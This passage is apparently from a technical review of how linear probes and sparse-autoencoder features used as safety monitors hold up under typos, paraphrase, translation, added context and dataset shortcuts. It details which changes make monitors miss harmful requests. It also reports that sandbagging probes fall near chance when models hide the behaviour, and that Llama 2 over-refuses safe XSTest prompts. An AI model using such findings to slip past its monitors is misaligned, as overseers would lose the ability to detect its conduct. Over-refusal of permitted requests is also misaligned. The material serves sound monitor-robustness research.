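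The wording of the added text also makes a large difference. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared several wordings on datasets the probe was not trained on. On Llama, an instruction to read the message carefully lowered TPR at 1% FPR by 9.1 points relative to adding nothing. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised TPR by 19.6 points. Replacing those labels with the meaningless labels A and B raised AUROC almost as much, but lowered TPR by 8.4 points. On Gemma, all three instructions raised TPR by at least 17 points. None of these tests included typing errors, so the best wording for detection may not be the most stable.

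### Unseen datasets and full paraphrases

The typo figures above come from test messages in the same 29 datasets that supplied the training texts. When David and colleagues held out one whole dataset at a time, average AUROC on clean text fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe. On the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless texts, the single-token probe's average TPR at 1% FPR was only 38.9%, even without typos.

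Typing errors then lowered this probe's detection rate by another 3.5 points on average. The average drop is small only because the rate was often already low. On one dataset, the probe caught 0.5% of malicious prompts before the errors were added. On the two datasets where it started at 82.4% and 93.5%, the rate fell by 11.2 and 8.1 points, similar to the original 12-point drop.

The added text raised clean performance on unseen datasets to 47.2%, but the typing errors then lowered it by 4.5 points, slightly more than without it. So the added text almost fully repairs the loss on familiar data, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a probe more stable on unfamiliar data. All of these probe tests used one layer of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, although the rotation faded in all three models.

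A typo also changes much less text than a paraphrase. The rotation a typo causes fades because unaltered tokens follow it, but a paraphrase may replace nearly every word up to the end of the message. Karne's softened requests are better evidence for that case. Among the requests the model answered, a probe that learned which tokens to weight barely outperformed a linear probe. Pooling can reduce the influence of a few damaged tokens but can't recover a signal that the new wording has weakened throughout the text.

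### Different readings find different directions

The reading position also affects which direction the probe learns. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer fitted two harm directions in each of four small chat models. One used the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens, and the other used the activation at the last token after the chat formatting. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart on average, yet each separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.99.

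The two readings seem to rely on largely separate signals. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations, AUROC fell by 0.19–0.40 for the last-token reading but changed by at most 0.02 for the pooled one. An edit that disturbs one probe could therefore leave the other unaffected, so a developer can learn little about a pooled probe from a stability test of a last-token probe on the same model. The prompts were all clean English, so it is still unknown whether a paraphrase would disturb both signals at once.

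Llorente-Saguer also found that the final punctuation mark alone separates two popular datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, because the harmful requests in AdvBench all end with a full stop and the harmless instructions in Alpaca almost never do. David and colleagues trained on both datasets, and two of their five typing errors change the final punctuation. AdvBench supplied only 520 of their 168,440 texts, too few to explain much of the 12-point loss. But if their other datasets have similar punctuation patterns, a probe reading right after the last punctuation mark could have learned them, and some of the loss would then come from the training data rather than the reading position.

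## When a probe has learned the wording of its training data

The full stops in AdvBench are one example of a common problem. Developers often take harmful requests from one source and harmless requests from another, so the two classes also differ in sentence form, vocabulary and topic. A probe can use any of these differences to separate the classes. If it does, it works well on new text from the same sources, but rewording a request can change its classification.

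Suppose every harmful text in the training data is a command and every harmless one is a question. Suppose also that each activation has only two entries, one for form and one for content. Harmful commands have the activation (3, 1) and harmless questions have (−3, −1), so form separates the classes three times as widely as content does. A support vector machine, a common kind of linear probe, uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes. Here, those are w = (3, 1) with b = 0, or a positive multiple of these weights. If any score above 0 triggers an alarm, the results are as follows.

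| Text | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (3, 1) | 10 | Alarm (right) |
| Harmless question | (−3, −1) | −10 | No alarm (right) |
| Harmless command | (3, −1) | 8 | Alarm (wrong) |
| Harmful question | (−3, 1) | −8 | No alarm (wrong) |

Training couldn't correct the last two verdicts because the data contained no harmless commands or harmful questions. If the developer adds harmless commands, which are the hard negatives in this example, the widest gap lies along w = (0, 1) and the probe ignores form.

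### Harmless content in a harmful sentence

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether real probes make these mistakes. They trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset for each probe. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out text from the same two datasets.

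Accuracy was far lower on new datasets. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets recognised between 0.4% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. They correctly classified 79–95% of the prompts in Dolly, a new harmless dataset, so they mostly treated unfamiliar text as harmless. In every model, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worse on AdvBench than the probe trained on the other harmful dataset. The likely reason, as in the invented example, is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and AdvBench of commands, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss AdvBench's requests.

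Wang and colleagues then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short runs of words (n-grams) appear in each class. On text from the training datasets, these classifiers reached accuracies of 84–100%, mostly above 95%, without any activations. A classifier can therefore pass the usual test on wording alone, but the probes could still have passed it in some other way.

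The next experiment separated form from content. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased these harmless sentences to change their form as well. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Test text | Right answer | Accuracy |
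|---|---|---|
| Original AdvBench requests | Harmful | 99.5% |
| Harmless content in the same sentence form | Harmless | 20.6% |
| The same harmless content, paraphrased | Harmless | 96.0% |

The right answer is "harmless" in both of the last two rows, so the probe raised a false alarm on 79.4% of the harmless sentences until they were paraphrased, and on 4.0% afterwards. At least 75% of these texts therefore changed verdict when only their wording had changed. (At one point Wang and colleagues write that a probe that understands harm should do worse on the harmless versions. That would be true only if "harmful" were still the right label, and their conclusions depend on the opposite.)

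The other models gave similar results. Accuracy on the unparaphrased harmless sentences was between 8% and 37% across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference.

However, Wang and colleagues never paraphrased the original harmful requests, so they did not measure how many a probe would miss after rewording. The low detection rates on new datasets suggest it would miss many, but new datasets differ in content as well as form. Those rates also make the 96% less impressive, because a probe that treats most unfamiliar text as harmless would score well on harmless paraphrases without recognising their content.

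Some of the harmless sentences may also have been odd. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model could read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", and some of the alarms would then be responses to what remained of the original request.

When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench. The probes' failure on new datasets therefore came from what they had learned, not from the models' inability to identify harmful prompts. Probing a different layer did not solve the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer detected 23% of AdvBench's requests, one on a middle layer 32%, and one on the last layer 42%.

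*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) removed the words that best predicted whether a prompt was malicious. Across several models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the harmless prompt outscored the malicious one in more than 90% of harmless-malicious pairs. Without those words, the probes relied on other, misleading features of the text.

### False alarms on XSTest

Wang and colleagues also ran their probes on the safe half of XSTest, which contains questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes raised false alarms on 40–80% of these questions.

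These questions come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether language models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some prompts use a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech ("How do I make my wife explode with laughter?"). Others have a harmless target, as in gutting a fish, or a harmless setting, as in building a weapon in Minecraft. The remaining types are definitions, historical events, two mixtures of real and nonsensical discrimination, and questions about the private details of public figures and of fictional characters.

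The other 200 prompts are unsafe. The researchers made each one by changing a safe prompt as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. A system that answers everything will fail on these prompts.

Models can make the same mistake as the probes. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a harmless setting. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, and more than half of those refusals concerned fictional characters' private details.

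All the harmless text used to train Wang and colleagues' probes came from ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and it included no requests about killing something. This put the probes at a disadvantage on this test. The 40–80% figure is therefore a good estimate of what happens when a developer trains only on easy negatives, but it doesn't establish that probes in general can't do better.

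There is evidence that they can. Balani and Panda trained a linear probe on XSTest itself and got an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out English prompts. Schwarz also cites an encouraging result from Kramár and colleagues, whose probe for Gemini had a false-positive rate of 6.71% on hard negatives, though that is almost ten times its 0.7% rate on general traffic.

### Hard negatives can have a style too

Adding harmless commands solved the problem in the invented example because form was the only shortcut. In real data, hard negatives remove only the shortcuts they contradict, and they may introduce others. Schwarz's matched pairs, each a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, provide a test of this.

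In the first version of the study, from July 2026, Schwarz reproduced a published method for finding a harm direction with AdvBench and Alpaca. The direction had an AUROC of 0.996–0.999 in three models on held-out text from ordinary datasets, but on 163 matched pairs its AUROC was 0.590 in Llama, 0.605 in Mistral and 0.690 in Qwen.

The direction did somewhat better within pairs, scoring the harmful request higher in 66%, 72% and 85% of them. This gap suggests that topic affects the score more than intended harm does. A harmless question about explosives can outscore a harmful one about a milder subject, even if its harmful counterpart scores higher still. A threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests would also have flagged between 78% and 92% of the harmless ones.

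Schwarz then trained new classifiers directly on the matched pairs. Their AUROC was 0.888–0.929 when both halves of a pair stayed on the same side of the train-test split. But language models had written the pairs in batches, and when Schwarz held out a whole batch, the AUROC fell to 0.661–0.780. For classifiers that used only word counts, it fell from about 0.85 to 0.56–0.60. Each batch seems to have had its own patterns of wording, and the activation classifiers probably learned some of them. Their AUROC fell less than that of the word-count classifiers, which suggests they also learned something more general.

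The classifiers trained on matched pairs also flagged 80–100% of the XSTest prompts. Even though they were trained on hard negatives, their false-alarm rate was about as high as the worst rate for Wang and colleagues' probes. A developer who adds hard negatives from one source therefore needs to test the probe on hard negatives from another.

### A probe trained on English and tested in Amharic

Translation is an extreme form of rewording, since it changes nearly every word. A probe trained on English that still works in another language can't be relying on English vocabulary alone. But it could be relying on topic, or on whether the text is a command, because translation preserves both.

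Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied why models answer harmful requests in some languages that they refuse in others. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, which have plenty of text on the web, and 43.9% in low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer.

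Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models fail to refuse in those languages because they don't detect harm. They took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages as a harmfulness direction. This direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several where the model usually failed to refuse. They concluded that many failures occur because the model encodes harmfulness but doesn't use that information to refuse.

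However, scores were lower overall in the low-resource languages, so a monitor that kept the threshold from the high-resource languages would miss harmful requests there even with a high AUROC. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved classification.

Balani and Panda objected that the harmless prompts were too easy. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages, using two datasets. The easy one combined harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the hard one was XSTest. The table gives AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages, along with the chrF score of the back-translations.

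| Language | chrF | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the easy set, the probe's AUROC was about 0.98 or better in every language. From the easy set to the hard one, mean AUROC fell by 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in the middle group and 0.276 in low-resource languages. The hard-set AUROC for Amharic was statistically indistinguishable from chance. For a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, the mean drop in low-resource languages was 0.251, although its AUROC for Amharic was already lower on the easy set, at 0.912.

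### Whether bad translation explains the loss

Machine translation is usually worse in low-resource languages, so the prompts may have lost their meaning before the model read them. Balani and Panda found that languages with lower chrF did lose more on Qwen, with a correlation of −0.75. But without Amharic, the correlation weakened to −0.46 and was no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal chrF, yet their losses were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. A language's resource level still predicted its loss after adjusting for chrF, with a partial correlation of 0.70.

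The number of tokens per word may explain more. For each word of the original English, Qwen's tokenizer needed about eight tokens in Telugu and about one in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda also adjusted for this, resource level was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the loss. Hindi doesn't fit this explanation, because it needed slightly more tokens per word than Amharic but lost only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

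XSTest is also unusually prone to a kind of translation error that chrF would miss. Translated word for word, a question about making someone "explode with laughter" could sound violent in the new language. Translating it back word for word would restore the English idiom and give a high chrF score. If the translation model does this more often in low-resource languages, some of the safe prompts would no longer be clearly safe, and the probe's AUROC would fall because their meaning had changed. AdvBench and Alpaca weren't written around double meanings, so this error would affect the easy set less.

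The harmful prompts in the two sets also come from different sources, and Balani and Panda chose the best layer for each set separately, using English scores. On Qwen, which has 28 layers, they chose layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. Karne found that, in another model, English sentences and their Russian paraphrases shared the most features in the lower-middle layers. Part of the loss could therefore come from reading a later layer, where languages may share fewer features.

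Balani and Panda tested only frozen, English-trained probes and never retrained one on, say, Amharic, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. The translated prompts were also versions of the prompts used to train the probe, so completely new requests in these languages would probably be harder to classify.

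Aziz and colleagues have some evidence that their direction captures more than style. When they removed it from the activations, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it made the models refuse more harmful requests in low-resource languages. A direction that tracked only sentence form would be unlikely to have these effects. But their direction may partly be a refusal direction, because they read activations at the prompt's final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model will refuse.

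The two studies reach different conclusions about what the model represents, but both imply that a probe and threshold developed in high-resource languages can fail in low-resource ones, and that a high AUROC against obviously harmless text does little to rule this out.

### An honesty direction and 106 reworded questions

The largest reported fall under ordinary paraphrase is in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, where the honesty direction's AUROC fell almost to chance, at 0.52–0.59. The study trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and the probe had to tell their activations apart.

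The paraphrase test used 106 questions that the probe had not been trained on, and the study reports no score for those questions in their original wording. The drop in score could therefore have come from the questions being new rather than from the rewording.

Other results in the study make that unlikely, because new questions alone did little to reduce the probes' performance. When no question appeared in both the training and test data of the main experiments, AUROC fell by at most 0.0192. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on MMLU, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models.

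But the paraphrase test may also have used different models. The study trained each version by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the original model. After the loss of the original computing environment, the adapters for the paraphrase test may have had different training settings. This could matter a great deal, because a probe could distinguish even two adapters trained on random, unrelated data, with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00. If the honesty probe had partly learned to recognise particular adapters, it could fail on new ones without any paraphrasing. (The study found little overlap between the honesty direction and the direction that distinguished the unrelated adapters, which counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude it.)

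The results also don't fit an effect of wording well. If wording were the cause, synonyms would probably have lowered the AUROC less than restructuring or back-translation, but within each model the three AUROCs differed by less than 0.02. A fault common to all three tests would explain this better. Scoring the original wording of the 106 questions with the same adapters would show whether paraphrase caused the fall. Until someone does that, the fall is weak evidence about paraphrase.

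### When the text gives the behaviour away

Monitors for a model's own behaviour can learn a different kind of shortcut. To get examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers often tell the model in the system prompt to underperform. The model may then discuss the plan in its written reasoning. A probe trained on these examples could learn to detect the instruction or the discussion instead of the underperformance.

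*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested whether probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Filtering out that text lowered the probes' AUROC, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.38.

The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the probes' AUROC on these models was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

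This differs from the failure on harmless sentences in AdvBench's form, because an instruction to sandbag does cause sandbagging, so a probe that detects the instruction is often right. But a paraphrase that states the plan less openly could weaken the probe's signal without changing the model's behaviour, and there may be no such text to detect when a model sandbags without being told to. Where the text does reveal the plan, a text-only monitor could catch it too.

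## Whether sparse-autoencoder features stay active under rewording

Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features seem to offer a way to avoid shortcuts of this kind. If one feature in an SAE's dictionary stands for violence, a developer can build a monitor on that feature and leave out the features for commands, question marks and final full stops. The monitor will be stable only if the violence feature stays active when someone rewords the text, and many SAEs select features in a way that can switch one off even when the model's activation has barely changed.

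### How a small shift switches a feature off

A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest feature scores and sets any negative scores among them to zero. A feature is active if its value is positive after both steps.

In this invented example, the dictionary has five features and k is 3.

| Feature | Score, original | Value, original | Score, paraphrase | Value, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
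| Questions | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Violence | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Urgency | 1.8 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Cooking | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The score for violence drops by only 0.1, but its value falls from 2.0 to 0 because urgency now ranks third. A monitor that raises an alarm when the value for violence is above 1 would flag the original and miss the paraphrase.

A feature's score before selection is itself a linear probe. That score would change only from 2.0 to 1.9, so a monitor using it would flag both texts. The jump to zero therefore comes from the selection step, not from a loss of information in the model. However, people usually name a feature based on texts where it is active, so its score on other texts may not mean what the name suggests.

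When k is large enough that fewer than k features have positive scores, no feature can displace another, but a feature still switches off if its own score falls to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, another common design, have no fixed k. Each feature switches off when its score falls below its own learned threshold.

### Features that miss texts like their own examples

Written as a formula, feature sensitivity is

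S = E[P(active on x′ | active on x)]

Here x is a text on which the feature is active and x′ is a rewrite of it. The probability is the share of rewrites of x on which the feature is still active, and E averages that share over the texts. If a feature is active on two texts and stays active on nine of ten rewrites of one and five of ten rewrites of the other, S is 0.7. S excludes texts on which the feature was inactive before rewriting, so a feature that is active on only a tenth of harmful requests could have a sensitivity of 1.

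In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a looser version in which x′ is a new text on the same theme instead of a paraphrase. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. The passages for a watermelon feature range from a sorbet recipe to an eating contest.

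The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 were highly interpretable, meaning that a language model given a description of the feature could predict well where it would be active. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 of them (6%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 had at most 0.2. A feature can therefore have a clear label and still be inactive on half or more of the texts the label describes.

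Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor examples. To check this, annotators compared new passages with a feature's usual examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Most of the failures therefore came from the features rather than from poorly written passages.

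The 6% figure may be too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and features that often switched off when their own examples were shortened. In million-feature SAEs, these two filters removed 79% of the features, and the remaining features may be simpler than average.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs that the researchers compared.

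Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is one known cause of low sensitivity. SAE training favours using few features at a time. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. On a text about algebra, the SAE can use one feature instead of two if the algebra feature also carries the information that the text is about mathematics, so the mathematics feature stays off. Looking only at texts that activate the mathematics feature wouldn't reveal this gap, because those texts would all be about mathematics.

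A harm monitor could have the same kind of gap. If a dictionary has one feature for weapons and another for explosives, changing "weapon" to "bomb" might activate the explosives feature instead of the weapons feature, and a monitor that reads only the weapons feature would miss the reworded request. Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features, so absorption may explain part of their lower sensitivity.

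### Raising the number of active features

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase 150 short texts twice each and checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They then trained GPT-2 SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and measured the sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5–5% of activations). The table gives averages over the three dictionary sizes. The last column is the share of texts for which the lowest score the SAE keeps and the highest it drops differ by less than 0.01.

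| k | Rare-feature sensitivity | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising k made rare features less stable but reduced the SAE's reconstruction error, from 1.35 to 0.89 in the largest dictionary. A developer who chooses an SAE by its reconstruction error could therefore get less stable features. Dictionary size changed stability by only about 0.02. Features active on at least half of all activations stayed at 0.95 or above in the main comparison, but a feature that common would be little use as an alarm.

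Tian and colleagues found the opposite on both points. Sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly with the number of active features. Their exclusion of rare features doesn't explain the conflict, because their threshold of 15 passages in two million tokens is much lower than Huang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5% of activations. Huang and colleagues left out many features that Tian and colleagues would have kept.

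The difference more likely comes from the tests. A new passage on the same theme may share the word that activates the feature, while a paraphrase may replace that word. Huang and colleagues also averaged all of a text's activations into one vector before selecting features, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at single tokens. Nobody has run both tests on the same SAEs, so a developer can't rely on a smaller k to make a monitor more stable.

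Many features useful for monitoring may also be rarer than any that Huang and colleagues scored. A feature for one kind of weapon, for example, is unlikely to be active on as many as one in 200 tokens of ordinary text.

### The margin to the cutoff

Huang and colleagues explain the loss of rare features by their margin, which is how far a feature's score is above the highest score that the SAE rejects. In the five-feature example, violence has a margin of 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 on the original text, and computers has one of 3.2. If a paraphrase changes a feature's margin m by η, the feature leaves the selected set when

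m + η < 0

For violence, η is −0.4 because its score falls by 0.1 and the score it must exceed to be selected rises by 0.3. The same change would leave computers well inside the selected set.

The researchers sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by margin. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the farthest group. These figures overstate the loss of active features because they include selected features with negative scores, which were never active.

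Using the margin to predict which features a paraphrase would switch off gave an AUROC of 0.728. The eight groups alone would imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so the lower figure presumably covers only features that were active. At six other layers of GPT-2, the AUROC was between 0.747 and 0.850.

How far a feature's activation is above its threshold also matters in SAEs that don't fix the number of active features. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the active features nearest their thresholds and 1.5% of those farthest above them. Across all 9,174 cases, it switched off about 24%.

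Without writing any paraphrases, a developer can measure the margin by which a monitor's feature exceeds its cutoff. If that margin is small on many known harmful requests, rewording will probably switch the feature off on some of them.

### Training features to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this instability by training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and rare features became even less stable.

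A more targeted method worked better. During training, the SAE processes pairs of texts and paraphrases as well as ordinary text. For each feature active on the original, the method adds a penalty of

max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

where a is the feature's score on the paraphrase and B is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff. The penalty is zero once the feature scores at least 0.01 more than B. The near-ties at the cutoff remain, but the features from the original text are more likely to stay on the right side of it.

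On 1,712 new pairs of texts and paraphrases, the repair raised rare-feature sensitivity from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Paraphrasing still switched off a rare feature nearly half the time. Correcting for chance removes most of the improvement.

The result may not carry over to newer models, because most of the evidence comes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The repair added only 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and subtracted 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B. Near-ties were more common in Qwen than in GPT-2, yet Qwen's rare features already had a sensitivity of 0.929 before the repair, compared with 0.647 for Gemma's. The choice of model can therefore matter more than k, and a developer has to measure sensitivity on the SAE that the monitor will use.

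Averaging the activations is another limitation, because a monitor usually selects features separately for each token. Averaging might remove a feature that is strong on only one word and keep one that is weak on every word.

Low sensitivity is sometimes correct. For example, a feature for the word "kill" should switch off when a paraphrase replaces it with "stop". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rare features may track words or grammar, which a paraphrase is supposed to change. Their averages include both these features and features for meaning, so the average sensitivity of the meaning features could be higher than 0.5.

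### Added context changes more features than small edits

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 published SAEs, none of them TopK, for eight models. They made six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and compared features at the same word, in a phrase that every version kept, so any difference came from the surrounding text. In one example, they put an unrelated sentence about an office window before a sentence about buying concert tickets.

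The overlap in the table is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The last two columns are from a separate test of safety classifiers, described below.

| Change | Overlap of active features | Verdicts changed, Gemma 3 4B | Verdicts changed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting task in front | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
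| Instruction to restate and answer | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Label or other formatting | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| A few words swapped | 0.78 | 5.5% or less | 5.5% |

For Gemma, swapping words changed 4.6% of verdicts. In all 27 SAEs, added context and formatting produced larger recurring shifts in the features than the two small edits did. Nearly half of the features active after such an addition had been inactive before it, even though the researchers compared them at the same word. The additions seem to affect the features mainly through attention. When Mei and Ma stopped Pythia, a small model, from attending to the added sentences, the shifts shrank to less than a tenth of their size.

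None of the six changes is a full paraphrase. Karne compared English sentences with their paraphrases and found an average overlap of 0.63, between the figures for small edits and for added context. Adding text around a request may therefore disturb its features more than rewording the request does, but the comparison is rough because Karne used a different model and compared features at the end of the sentence.

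### How feature shifts change a safety verdict

A linear classifier on SAE features works like a linear probe, so its score changes by the weighted sum of the changes in the features:

score(x′) − score(x) = Σ w_f × (change in feature f)

where w_f is the classifier's weight for feature f and the sum runs over all features. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.7 above the alarm threshold, and a rewrite changes three features as follows (again with invented numbers).

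| Feature | Weight | Change in value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Computers | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Politeness | 0.1 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

The score falls by 1.1, to 0.4 below the threshold, and the classifier misses the request. The politeness feature changes the most but has little effect on the score because its weight is small.

Mei and Ma trained classifiers of this kind on 1,200 harmful and harmless prompts, then altered the test prompts without changing the classifiers. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the alteration, while AUROC stayed above 0.90. Even before the alterations, the classifiers missed 23% of harmful prompts in Gemma and 33% in Llama.

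The size of the feature shifts was almost uncorrelated with the loss of classifier margin (0.12 in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama). The margin is the distance between the classifier's score and the threshold, counted as positive when the verdict is right. In Llama, extra punctuation left most features in place but reduced the average margin by 0.46, while an unrelated sentence replaced nearly half the features and barely changed the average margin.

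The original margin was much more informative than the number of features that changed. Among prompts the classifiers first got right, it predicted which they would repeatedly misclassify after alterations, with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Subtracting the average loss of margin on a few trial alterations from the original margin raised both figures to about 0.96. A count of changed features is therefore not enough to identify fragile verdicts, and a developer also needs the weights and the original score.

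A small group of features also caused many of the errors. For each prompt, the researchers picked up to 20 features whose values had shifted in a consistent direction on the trial alterations. When they restored these features to their original values on new alterations, about 72% of the errors disappeared in both models.

### Personality features after a full paraphrase

Some features remain active after extensive rewording. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features related to five personality traits in a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, using 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one gives the reaction of someone high in the trait and the other gives the reaction of someone low in it. After choosing one feature per trait, the researchers had a language model paraphrase all the sentences.

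The table counts the sentences in which each feature was active on at least one token. The study doesn't list the counts for the original sentences, but they follow from the percentages it gives for individual tokens.

| Trait | High, original | High, paraphrased | Low, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 | 224 | 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 | 349 | 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 | 446 | 148 |
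| Neuroticism | 322 | 252 | 101 |
| Openness | 234 | 208 | 113 |

After paraphrasing, all five features were still active on far more high-trait sentences than low-trait ones. Only the neuroticism feature was no longer active on a large share of its high-trait sentences, about a fifth.

These are group totals, so they don't measure how sensitive each feature is. The agreeableness feature could have stopped activating on 50 sentences and started activating on 72 others. The test was also fairly easy to pass. The researchers had picked features that separated the two groups well, each feature could activate anywhere in the sentence, and the paraphrasing model's instructions described the trait, so the model could have added words typical of it.

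The conscientiousness feature is the most surprising of the five because it was active mostly on full stops. It can't just be a punctuation feature, since it was active on only 20 of the low-trait sentences, which presumably end in full stops too. The model seems to gather information about the sentence at the final full stop, where this feature picks it up. The feature could therefore stay active when words are replaced with synonyms but fail when a user leaves out the full stop, a case Zhang and colleagues did not test.

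A stable feature can still be a poor monitor. The extraversion feature was active on 89% of the paraphrased high-trait sentences but also on 30% of the low-trait ones. Raising the threshold above zero would reduce those false alarms, but a smaller drop in activation after paraphrasing would then be enough to make the monitor miss a high-trait sentence.

### Monitors with one feature and with many

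If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a single feature is active, and that feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, rewording will hide half of the requests that the monitor used to catch. If the monitor used three such features and raised an alarm when any of them was active, rewording would hide 12.5% (0.5³) of the requests on which all three were active, provided that the features dropped out independently. They probably don't, since one added sentence can change nearly half of the active features at once. Using three features can also produce up to three times as many false alarms as using one.

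In a classifier with many features, one feature can also make up for the loss of another. If a paraphrase replaces "weapon" with "bomb" and the explosives feature activates instead of the weapons feature, a classifier with similar weights for both will give nearly the same score. But it may not have learned both weights, because developers often train such classifiers to use as few features as possible, and when two features usually occur together, training may keep only one. Mei and Ma's classifier for Gemma used only 415 of about 65,000 features.

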